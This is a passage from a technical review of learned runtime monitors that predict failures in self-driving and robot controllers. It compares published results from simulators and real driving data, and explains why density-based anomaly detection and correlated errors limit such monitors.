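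GANs are still used as parts of larger systems. *CAN Bus Intrusion Detection Based on Auxiliary Classifier GAN and Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) trains classifiers with a GAN and adds a check for unfamiliar data. *GAN-Augmented and LLM-Enhanced Intrusion Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (Andrushkevich, Pooranian and colleagues, 2026) combines a GAN with a large language model.

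## How well do learned monitors predict driving failures?

In simulation, the best learned monitors raise an alarm before most crashes, typically a few seconds ahead, but they also raise alarms on many drives that end safely. Monitors trained on examples of failure have mostly done better than those trained only on normal driving. None of the studies behind these findings includes an adversarially trained detector.

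The results depend heavily on what the testers count as a failure. Some count disagreements between the controller and a human driver, because these can be found using only ordinary driving recordings. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, measured how far a driving model's predictions differed from human drivers' manoeuvres, and trained a second model to predict that difference from camera images. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. It found that saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, predicted such errors better than the images themselves did. But a five-degree error may be harmless on a wide road, and other researchers have counted crashes in a simulator instead.

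### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Stocco and Calzana (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an input monitor that later studies often use for comparison, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested it with three steering networks, including DAVE-2, on three tracks in a Udacity simulator. All three could drive several laps without a failure in the conditions they had trained in. The simulator then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, and recorded every time a car hit something or left the road.

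SelfOracle's score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error for the camera image, averaged over several consecutive images. Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive numbers with a long upper tail, to the errors from normal driving. They set the threshold at the value that these errors should exceed 5% or 1% of the time. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

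| Model and intended false-alarm rate | AUROC | Failures predicted | False alarms in familiar conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 0.924 | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 0.924 | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Recurrent network, 5% | 0.915 | 10% | 0% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the rate in the detailed results is 4.6%. With three-second windows, a rate of 4.6% means roughly 50 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. In the altered conditions, only 28% of the alarms preceded a failure.

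Monitors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently in use. The recurrent network, which predicts each image from earlier ones, had almost as high an AUROC as the variational autoencoder but predicted far fewer failures, because the threshold set from the fitted curve was too high. That threshold should have produced false alarms in 5% of normal windows but produced none.

Stocco and Calzana report that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead. They caution that this may be partly because the anomalies on the test tracks were designed to grow steadily. The networks failed only in conditions missing from their training data, such as rain, so SelfOracle may have been responding to those conditions rather than to a coming failure. The experiment does not show whether SelfOracle would predict a failure on a familiar, sunny road. It probably would not, because its score depends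 only on the image and not on which network is steering.

ThirdEye (2022) was an attempt to include the controller in the monitoring. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), ThirdEye computes an attention map for each image, showing which parts of the image the steering network used to produce its command. The anomaly score is either the map's average brightness or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map. Grewal and colleagues object that these scores only approximate the network's uncertainty and that computing the maps while driving takes considerable time.

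They tested two more direct measures of uncertainty. One repeats the prediction several times with random parts of the steering network switched off and measures how much the results vary. The other, called a deep ensemble, trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their steering commands differ. For example, driving conditions probably resemble the training data if five copies output angles between 4 and 6 degrees, but probably don't if the angles range from −10 to 15 degrees.

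The test used the same simulator and over 250 failures. Some came from bad weather, and others from steering networks the testers had deliberately made faulty, so a car could fail even when the image was ordinary. The uncertainty measures detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, often several seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues report that deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. Stocco and Tonella had also worked on both older methods, so the comparison is unlikely to have treated those methods unfairly.

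On the simpler reading of its design, the command monitor of Patel and colleagues compares the controller's command with another network's prediction for the same image. Deep ensembles also compare steering predictions, and are therefore the most similar method that has been tested. They succeeded with networks trained only by ordinary regression, without a generator.

### Do a controller's internal features help?

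ThirdEye and the uncertainty measures require access to the controller's network, which a supplier may not want to give. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that a monitor could predict failures at least as well without this access, using the controller's output and the state of the vehicle.

Advani and colleagues ran their main test on VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. For each moment in nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings, VAD outputs six positions the car should reach over the next three seconds. They counted a failure when these positions were on average more than 2 metres from where the human driver went. They trained small networks on labelled failures from one set of drives and tested them on other drives.

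One of these monitors received VAD's internal features, the 512 numbers that represent the situation inside the planner, and reached an AUROC of 0.868. Another reached 0.924 with only 24 numbers: nine for the vehicle's state, three for the driving command (a route instruction such as "turn left") and twelve for the planned path. Adding the internal features to this second monitor gave 0.917, which is no measurable gain.

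The comparison could be circular because the planned path also helps to define the failure, so Advani and colleagues repeated it with other measures. Two of these measures, closeness to other road users and contact with the road's edge, depend on surroundings that the 24 numbers do not describe.

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | State, driving command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
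| Average distance from the human's path over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision that the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Over 1 m to the side of the human's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction over 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
| Contact with the road's edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

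The internal features gave no statistically clear improvement on any of these measures, but a less careful comparison would have made them look valuable. On the measure that includes collisions, the internal features reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for a monitor with only the vehicle's state and the driving command, and 0.815 for one with only the path and the driving command. The 24 numbers score higher than the internal features only when they are used together.

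Advani and colleagues found the same pattern with LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. They counted a failure when the lanes it found were on average more than half a metre out of place. This criterion leaves out lanes that LaneSegNet missed and lanes it reported that did not exist, which may be the more dangerous errors. A monitor that received the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780, one that received only a description of the finished map reached 0.825, and one that received both reached 0.811.

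The high values for VAD apply mainly to disagreement with a human driver. By the measure that includes collisions, VAD failed in 31% of the 5,119 test moments, which would be implausibly high if the measure counted only dangerous mistakes. Much of the disagreement was about speed. After three seconds, 79% of the planned positions were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's, while 31.5% were more than a metre to the side. The AUROC was only about 0.70 for closeness to other road users, which is a more direct measure of hazard. VAD also never controlled a car in this test, so its errors could not build up from one image to the next.

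Anomaly detection also did poorly at predicting VAD's failures. Advani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to VAD's image features from the training drives, without using failure labels, and scored each test moment by how unusual its features were. For the measure that includes collisions, the AUROC was 0.500, no better than guessing. With features from the planner's overhead view of the scene, it was 0.526. A likely reason is that the test drives resembled the training drives, so VAD's failures had little to do with unfamiliar scenes. In SelfOracle's test, by contrast, the failures came from weather that was new to the networks. Scoring how unusual the features were did predict LaneSegNet's errors, with an AUROC of up to 0.729.

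### What this implies for a detector that scores commands

The audit partly supports the use of command monitors, because it shows that a controller's output can reveal a lot about whether the controller is failing. But the monitor that did best for VAD received no image. A detector that compares a command with a camera image therefore needs to outperform one that receives only the command and the vehicle's state. Otherwise, it may have learned only that some commands are wrong more often than others.

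Patel and colleagues did not test whether a monitor without a camera could flag their two staged crashes, but the crashes would differ in this respect. In the "early left" crash, the driver steered left on a straight stretch. A monitor without a camera might flag this because sharp left turns are rare. In the "late right" crash, the driver went straight where the vehicle had to turn. Going straight is probably the most common command, so only a monitor that uses the image could flag it. The late right crash is therefore better evidence that their detector compares the command with the scene.

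Scores on the measure based on the car's final direction can also mislead. A monitor that received only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795. VAD's direction was rarely wrong on straight stretches but often wrong in turns, so knowing that the car was about to turn was enough to rank most failures above most normal moments. On strongly curved paths, where these failures were most common, every monitor performed close to chance.

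For example, suppose a controller fails in 16 of the 800 moments when it drives straight and in 80 of the 200 moments when it turns. A monitor gives every turn a score of 1 and everything else 0.

| | Failures | Normal moments |
|---|---|---|
| Turning (score 1) | 80 | 120 |
| Driving straight (score 0) | 16 | 784 |

The detector's AUROC is 0.85, but it doesn't distinguish bad turns from good ones, so in practice it would raise an alarm at every bend. Steering commands are larger in bends, so a detector that scores them can easily flag bends by accident. Its designers should report the AUROC separately for bends and straight roads.

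The 0.924 came from a network trained on labelled failures. An adversarially trained detector has no such labels and learns only which commands drivers gave. Advani and colleagues did not test how well such a detector's score, computed from the same 24 numbers, would predict VAD's failures.

### Learning from drives that end in a crash

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained a monitor on crashes. It monitors Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo uses separate modules, rather than a single end-to-end network, to detect other road users, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. EvoEye reads the messages from all four modules over the last five time steps (a quarter of a second) and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds.

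The training data came from simulated drives on a highway where vehicles cut in and at a junction without protected turns. A collision ended 36 of the 107 highway drives and 137 of the 177 junction drives. Each moment was labelled unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. These labels record what happened in the simulation. Designers can also compute labels with reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a collision can still be avoided.

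Cheng and colleagues chose thresholds to give false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% on separate drives, then applied them unchanged to the test drives. The table shows the results, with false-alarm rates and drive counts calculated from the published precision, recall and size of each test set.

| Situation and target rate | False-alarm rate in the test | Unsafe moments detected | Crash drives with an alarm | Safe drives with an alarm |
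|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 7.0% | 48.9% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, 1% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 4.8% | 64.8% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 0.7% | 25.2% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

At the 5% target, EvoEye warned of all but one of the crashes, but it also raised an alarm in most of the drives that ended safely, even though an average highway drive lasted only about 22 seconds. Some of these false alarms may have been reasonable, since the situations were designed to be dangerous and a near miss counted as safe. But a car that braked hard at every alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and could cause accidents behind it. The stricter threshold worked much better at the junction than on the highway, where it still gave false alarms in 30 of 50 safe drives.

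Half of the warnings came at least 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and at least 2.8 seconds before it at the junction. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops from 50 kilometres an hour in about 1.7 seconds, so automatic braking could often prevent the crash. A person would usually need longer, and Bojarski and colleagues allowed six seconds for a human takeover. EvoEye's computation takes only 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

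The 4.2-second warning time on the highway falls outside the three-second window, so in at least half of the highway crashes the warning came at a moment labeled safe. Each of these warnings may have been an early sign of danger or a false alarm that happened to precede a crash.

For comparison, Cheng and colleagues gave the same messages to an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle and trained only on moments without a collision. At the 5% target, it detected 11.1% of the unsafe moments on the highway and 23.4% at the junction. It raised an alarm in 24 of the 25 highway drives with a crash, but also in all 50 safe ones.

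EvoEye also uses a search program to find situations that the monitor misjudges. For six hours, the program changed the speeds, positions and timing of the simulated vehicles, favoring situations similar to those in which the monitor's estimate had been most wrong. Cheng and colleagues then retrained the monitor on the results. At the 5% target, the share of unsafe moments it detected rose from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the junction. Retraining on six hours of randomly chosen situations raised the share only to 69.5% at the junction and lowered it to 42.6% on the highway.

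This search resembles adversarial training in aiming new examples at the monitor's current weaknesses, but it labels them differently. A GAN labels everything its generator produces as false, even a command that a careful driver might give. The simulator runs each new situation to the end and records whether the car crashed, so a realistic example still gets the right label. The same kind of search hardly helped the autoencoder, whose F1 fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the junction.

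The results cover only two situations with one driving system, and the training and test drives both came from those two situations. The results don't show how well EvoEye would predict a collision in a situation it had not trained on, such as a roundabout.

### A strict limit on false alarms

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines how many anomalies a monitor can find when it is allowed very few false alarms. The monitor checks a self-driving car's record of other road users' positions, speeds and directions over time. If this record is wrong, the car may plan a path into another vehicle.

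The monitor uses a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). During training, one network receives an object's track with some time steps hidden and learns to predict another network's representation of those steps. The first network doesn't have to reproduce every detail of the data, and it needs no labelled anomalies. Standard methods then measure how far a new track's representation is from those of normal tracks.

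Fertig and colleagues copied real tracks from nuScenes and added about 5 metres per second to the object's speed at a single time step in each copy. The main version of their detector reached an AUROC of 0.877. It detected 52.9% of the altered tracks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 23.4% at a rate of 1%. When set to detect 95% of the altered tracks, it also flagged 52.8% of the unaltered ones.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a car in traffic. The recordings contain at least 22 suitable tracks per 20 seconds, so the monitor would raise about 40 false alarms an hour. However, Fertig and colleagues intend it to collect unusual cases for engineers to examine later, not to intervene in the driving, so a false alarm takes up engineers' time but does not cause a sudden stop.

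A strict limit on false alarms can also change which method is best. With one of the standard methods, replacing the raw tracks with the learned representation raised the AUROC from 0.698 to 0.791, but all of the improvement was at false-alarm rates too high for practical use. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of altered tracks detected fell from 14.8% to 11.4%.

This experiment measures how well the monitor detects one kind of artificial data error. It involved no driving, so its detection rates cannot be compared with EvoEye's.

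### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robot arms provide another test of monitors trained without failures. Many robot arms, like DAVE-2, learn by copying people, and their designers have mostly recordings of success. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared nine anomaly scores on such robots. The controllers used diffusion or a related generative method to produce a short sequence of movements at a time. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot did not complete the task, for example because it dropped an object or misfolded a towel.

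Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 attempts each, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 50 each. They changed the conditions by moving the camera, crumpling the towel or using a towel of a new colour. They set most of the thresholds by conformal calibration on successful attempts. The table ranks four of the scores by accuracy across combinations of task, conditions and accuracy measure.

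| Score | What it receives | Simulation, 16 cases: best (in top three) | Real robot, 12 cases: best (in top three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | 9 or 10 (11) | 7 (9) |
| Random network distillation | Observation and action | 2 (10) | 0 (8) |
| STAC | Action | 4 (9) | Not tested |
| Distance to clusters | Observation | 0 (3) | 1 (7) |

The paper gives both 9 and 10 for the winning score, logpZO. This score uses a flow, a generative model that turns an observation step by step into a list of numbers. These numbers look like standard random noise for familiar observations and tend to be larger for unfamiliar ones, so the sum of their squares can serve as an anomaly score.

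Random network distillation is closest in purpose to a command monitor because it scores the observation and the planned action together. It uses data from successful attempts to train one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error is the score, and it is larger for unfamiliar pairs of observation and action. Xu and colleagues call this a one-class discriminator, but it is unrelated to the discriminator of a GAN and has no generator.

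STAC compares successive plans and treats a sudden change as a sign of trouble. It needs 256 sampled plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO. Its alarms usually came after a successful attempt would have finished, which is too late to be useful.

The best score did not use the action, but this does not show that actions are uninformative, because the scores also differ in how they work. Xu and colleagues chose each score's inputs to suit its method or, where several combinations were possible, by how well they performed. Accuracy was moderate. Even with the best score chosen for each case, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts without an alarm was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. When conditions changed on the real robots, thresholds set under familiar conditions often marked nearly every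 attempt as a failure.

Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. This fits the audit of VAD, where a few numbers about the vehicle and its plan were enough. It also suggests that a monitor can make little use of the images it receives.

Later work has combined several kinds of check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses STAC to find inconsistent actions and a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about video) to check whether the robot is making progress. A robot that keeps repeating a useless movement would pass the consistency check but fail the progress check. Other recent monitors, including *SAFE* (2025), *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), are for vision-language-action models,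 which turn images and a written instruction into movements.

### No direct comparison with adversarial training

None of these studies tests an adversarially trained detector against the other monitors on the same driving task. Burruss and colleagues name GANs as a popular choice for monitoring but compared their own detector only with an ordinary steering network. Their detector reached an F1 of 93.5% on images of a track with and without the black line. The GAN experiments on cruise control and street scenes used other data and definitions of failure. Patel and colleagues reported no detection rate for the crashes they staged, so it is unknown whether their command monitor would predict more failures than a deep ensemble, or even more than SelfOracle.

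The comparison would not be hard to run, because Stocco and Calzana published their simulator and labelled failures, and DAVE-2 already drives in it. Researchers could train an EBGAN on the same recordings as the other monitors and compare how many failures each predicts at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison should also include a plain regression network, to measure what the generator adds, and a monitor that receives the command and the speed but no image. The most informative failures would be those of faulty steering networks on familiar, sunny roads. The images there contain nothing unusual for an image-only autoencoder to detect, but a monitor that compares the image with the command could still detect that the car is steering the wrong way.

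## Why can a learned detector miss a dangerous command?

A learned detector scores how well a command fits its training data, but the danger of a command depends on what happens after it is carried out. So even a detector that learned its training data perfectly would miss some dangerous commands. Real detectors miss more, because they learn from limited recordings, often the same ones used to train the controller, and because somebody may be trying to evade them.

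### Familiar commands that cause crashes

These driving cases cover the four combinations of anomaly and hazard.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The car follows a gentle bend on a dry, empty road | The car passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare, as most of the recorded drivers did |
| Anomalous | The car uses the wrong side of the road because a police officer is waving traffic past a crash | The car turns sharply into the oncoming lane on a straight road |

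A perfect anomaly detector raises an alarm for both cases in the bottom row and neither case in the top row, so it flags the police officer's diversion but not the close pass.

Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers kept straight and passed a cyclist too closely, while 30% moved out. If the energy of a command is the negative natural logarithm of its share, going straight has an energy of 0.36 and moving out has an energy of 1.20. With a threshold of 1, the monitor accepts the dangerous command and flags the safe one. More recordings of the same drivers would only make these energies more accurate. The designers could delete the close passes from the recordings, but they would first have to decide that passing closely is a hazard, and the recordings don't contain that information.

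A large controller error doesn't reliably indicate danger either. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) studied this in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, using a simulated aircraft that taxies along a runway. A neural network uses the image from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula then converts the two estimates into a turning command.

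Gupta and colleagues computed whether the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds for about a million combinations of position and heading. They compared the results with the size of the network's errors. In some places the aircraft stayed on the runway despite large errors, while in others small errors led it off the runway. Changing the error threshold for an anomaly did not remove this mismatch. This is probably because an aircraft in the middle of the runway has room to recover, while one near the edge and pointing outwards does not.

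They then trained a classifier on 240,000 simulated images, each labelled by whether the aircraft would leave the runway from the position shown. At a new time of day and at two new airports, it detected 90% to 97% of the hazardous images. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, where two almost identical images can have different outcomes. In one test environment, slowing the aircraft after each alarm reduced the share of starting positions that led off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%. Most of the failures remained even though the classifier was trained with a definition of failure and a simulator that showed where each starting position led, both of which a detector trained on driving recordings lacks.

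### Foreign images that look more normal than the training data

Many detectors treat an input as anomalous if its probability density is low. They use density because a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, has zero probability of taking any exact value. A model can instead give the probability per degree around that value.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether low density identifies images unlike the training data in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute densities exactly, on a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. In a second test, they trained it on pictures of clothing and gave it handwritten digits. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, then divided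 by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models gave the foreign images a higher density. Each colour photograph has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the density of a house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a photograph like those the model had trained on. A monitor that raised an alarm at low density would not have flagged the house numbers.

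Two other types of generative model, including a variational autoencoder, had the same fault. Averaging five Glow models did not help. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout training. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not score the images of animals and vehicles higher than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to contrast. The house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as the other photographs but vary less around them, so they lie close to the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. Moving any picture's pixels towards grey raised its density, and images of a single colour had the highest density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most likely when the new data are simpler than the training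 data. It includes energy-based models among those that estimate densities.

Fog also removes contrast, so a density model might rate a foggy road as more normal than a clear one. But Nalisnick and colleagues did not test driving scenes, and they left out GANs because nobody had a settled way to compute their densities. SelfOracle predicted failures in conditions that included fog, but it used reconstruction error, not density.

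*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, a later paper by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), explains why normal data need not have the highest density. If a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 75 heads that almost every real result is one of them, and 100 heads in a row would be very suspicious. The paper therefore proposes raising an alarm when the density is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. This detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

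### A change of units changes the anomalies

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that low density is an unreliable sign of an anomaly, even in one dimension and with a perfect model, because density depends on the units. The problem therefore applies to a steering command, which is a single number, as well as to images with thousands of values.

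DAVE-2's command u is the inverse of the turning radius r. Suppose that on a certain winding road the recorded commands range from 0.01 to 0.05 per metre, which correspond to radii from 100 down to 20 metres. Suppose also that the density of u falls in a straight line over this range, so that the gentlest bend has five times the density of the tightest. An engineer could equally well record the radius. The density then becomes

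p(r) = p(u) · |du/dr| = p(u) / r²

because equal steps in u correspond to very unequal steps in r.

| Command | Density per unit of u | Density per metre of r |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle bend (u = 0.01, r = 100 m) | 41.7 | 0.0042 |
| Tight bend (u = 0.05, r = 20 m) | 8.3 | 0.0208 |

The tight bend is less normal than the gentle one by a factor of five in terms of u, but the order reverses, by the same factor, in terms of r. Both densities are exactly right, and the drivers, road and commands are the same in each case.

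Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give data points almost any densities. For example, an engineer could replace each command with the fraction of recorded commands smaller than it. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every command has a density of 1 and none stands out as unusual.

Inverse radius is mathematically convenient because a straight road has no finite radius. Even if other coordinates seem strange, this convenience does not imply that commands with a low density in these units are the dangerous ones.

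The problem disappears if the score is a ratio of two densities. Suppose a generator produces commands evenly over the range of u, with a density of 25. The ratio of recorded density p to generated density q is then 1.67 for the gentle bend and 0.33 for the tight one. Converting to r divides both densities by r², so the ratios stay the same. The best discriminator of an ordinary GAN, p/(p + q), depends only on this ratio, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply to it wherever the generator produces commands. The objection still applies to an energy equal to the negative logarithm of p, as in the method of Dai and colleagues.

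Using the ratio requires guessing how anomalies are distributed, a drawback Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. In a GAN, this guess comes from the generator, whose training gives it no information about real faults. If the generator ends up matching the data, the ratio becomes 1 everywhere.

### Is the model to blame?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the house-number result comes from badly estimated densities, not from the use of density itself. In their view, a photograph of a house number would never appear in a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, however large. Its true density is therefore zero in any units, so a perfect model would detect it.

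A small error in a learned model can make foreign images look more normal than normal ones. Suppose there are a million normal images, each with a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 foreign images with a probability of zero. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability to the foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of 1 in a million, which is higher than the 0.99 in a million left for each normal image.

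Ordinary quality checks would hardly reveal this. The model still produces normal images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on normal images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With only 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already attributed this kind of failure to wrong models, using the example of a bell curve fitted to data that are rarely near its centre. The curve is highest at the centre even though few data lie there, just as averaging the left and right commands at a fork gives a command that steers towards the divider.

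Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight random noise to the images would make every density positive, so we can't assume that normal and foreign images never overlap. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts its explanation from the difference between where a model's density is highest and where its typical samples lie.

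Zhang and colleagues' assumption seems reasonable for pictures of house numbers, but much less so for steering commands. A careful driver will occasionally swerve hard to avoid a child, and a faulty controller can output the same command. Zhang and colleagues prove that when normal and bad cases overlap like this, no detector can separate them perfectly, even with a perfect model of the normal data.

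They also show that a better model can then be a worse detector. In one experiment, they generated the normal images with a trained Glow model, which made it an exact model of those images, and trained a second Glow on them. The imperfect copy separated these images from celebrity photographs with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the original. Improving a density model therefore does not guarantee that it will catch more faults.

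The two sides agree that no detector can work against every possible anomaly. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score computed from one sample at a time, some distribution other than the normal one produces exactly the same spread of scores. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, and a faulty controller always goes left. Each of its commands is as normal as a driver's, so a monitor that judges commands one at a time does no better than guessing. The designer therefore has to specify which faults matter before anyone can judge whether a score is good.

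### What normal recordings can and cannot teach

Learning theory addresses the broader question of when it is possible to learn to detect anomalies from normal examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on this question. It defines detection as learnable for a set of situations if some training method approaches the performance of the best available detector as the number of normal examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

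Detection is provably not learnable across the set of all possible situations, except in trivial cases. The difficulty is that a fault can produce the same commands as careful driving. Suppose careful drivers always go straight at a certain spot, and a certain fault also makes the controller go straight. If the fault causes 10% of the commands there, a detector that accepts going straight is wrong 10% of the time, and one that flags it is wrong 90% of the time. If the fault causes 90% of the commands, the numbers are reversed. The recordings of careful driving are the same in both situations, so no training method can determine from them which detector is better.

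Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- The detectors have limited complexity, in the sense of a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns a set of classifiers can fit.
- For any given input, at least one of the detectors would flag it.
- There is no limit to the number of inputs that a detector can accept.

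Limited complexity normally makes it possible to learn a classifier, but it fails here because the training data contain no examples of bad commands to show where the normal region ends.

For fully connected neural networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but each of the command monitor's images has 49,152 values with 256 levels each, which allows 2 to the power of 393,216 possible images. In the worst case, a detector could need to see most of the normal ones.

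Fang and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for a limited number of normal distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector is close to the best possible at both accepting normal data and flagging every kind of anomaly under consideration. A simple limit on steering meets this condition if the only faults are wild swerves that no careful driver makes, but no detector meets it if the faults include going straight where careful drivers also go straight. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

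*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the situation, which turns several of the negative results into positive ones. But an engineer who doesn't know which situation applies still can't work out how many recordings are enough.

These theorems describe worst cases, so they don't imply that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. A detector may do well on the faults that actually occur, but showing that it will requires evidence about those faults, which recordings of normal driving can't provide.

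### When the controller and the monitor fail together

A monitor adds little safety if it fails in the same cases as the controller. The rate of failures without an alarm is

P(controller fails) · P(monitor misses it, given that the controller fails)

The second factor equals the monitor's general miss rate only if the controller's and monitor's errors are independent. Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses 1% of bad commands in general.

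| In one million cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Controller failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that the monitor misses | 1% | 50% |
| Failures without an alarm | 10 | 500 |
| Overall rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

A 1% miss rate in a test is compatible with either column. If the test set contains 50,000 staged faults and 1,000 real controller failures, a monitor that detects every staged fault but misses half the real failures has an overall miss rate of just under 1%. A test meant to support the first column has to use the controller's own failures. The monitor would have to catch 299 of them in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. If the controller fails in one of every 1,000 cases, collecting that many failures takes about 300,000 cases.

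In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as software engineers had hoped. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without working together. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independent errors would explain. Some cases were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same ones.

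Two neural networks trained on the same recordings have even more in common than two programmers do. If low sun makes a strip of tar look like a lane marking, both networks may steer 0.2 too far to the left, and a monitor that compares their commands will find almost no difference. Patel and colleagues' staged crashes could not reveal this kind of failure.

Gupta and colleagues observed shared errors directly when they monitored the taxiing network with a deep ensemble of five copies. In some positions, all five confidently made the same kind of wrong estimate, so the monitor raised no alarm. In others, near the middle of the range, they disagreed although the aircraft was safe. In the driving simulator of Grewal and colleagues, however, ensembles detected most failures. The overlap between two networks' errors evidently varies with the task, so it has to be measured for each one.

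A detector trained on different data from the controller can still share its blind spots. Yellow lines on one test runway confused the taxiing network, and the classifier that Gupta and colleagues had trained to recognise hazards often failed to flag them because none of its training runways had yellow lines. A check that works on a different principle, such as a sensor that measures the vehicle's rotation or a rule about tyre grip, is less likely to fail for the same reason as a camera network. It has blind spots too, but probably different ones.

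### Deliberate manipulation

Everything so far concerns accidental faults. The independence calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can look for cases the monitor misses.

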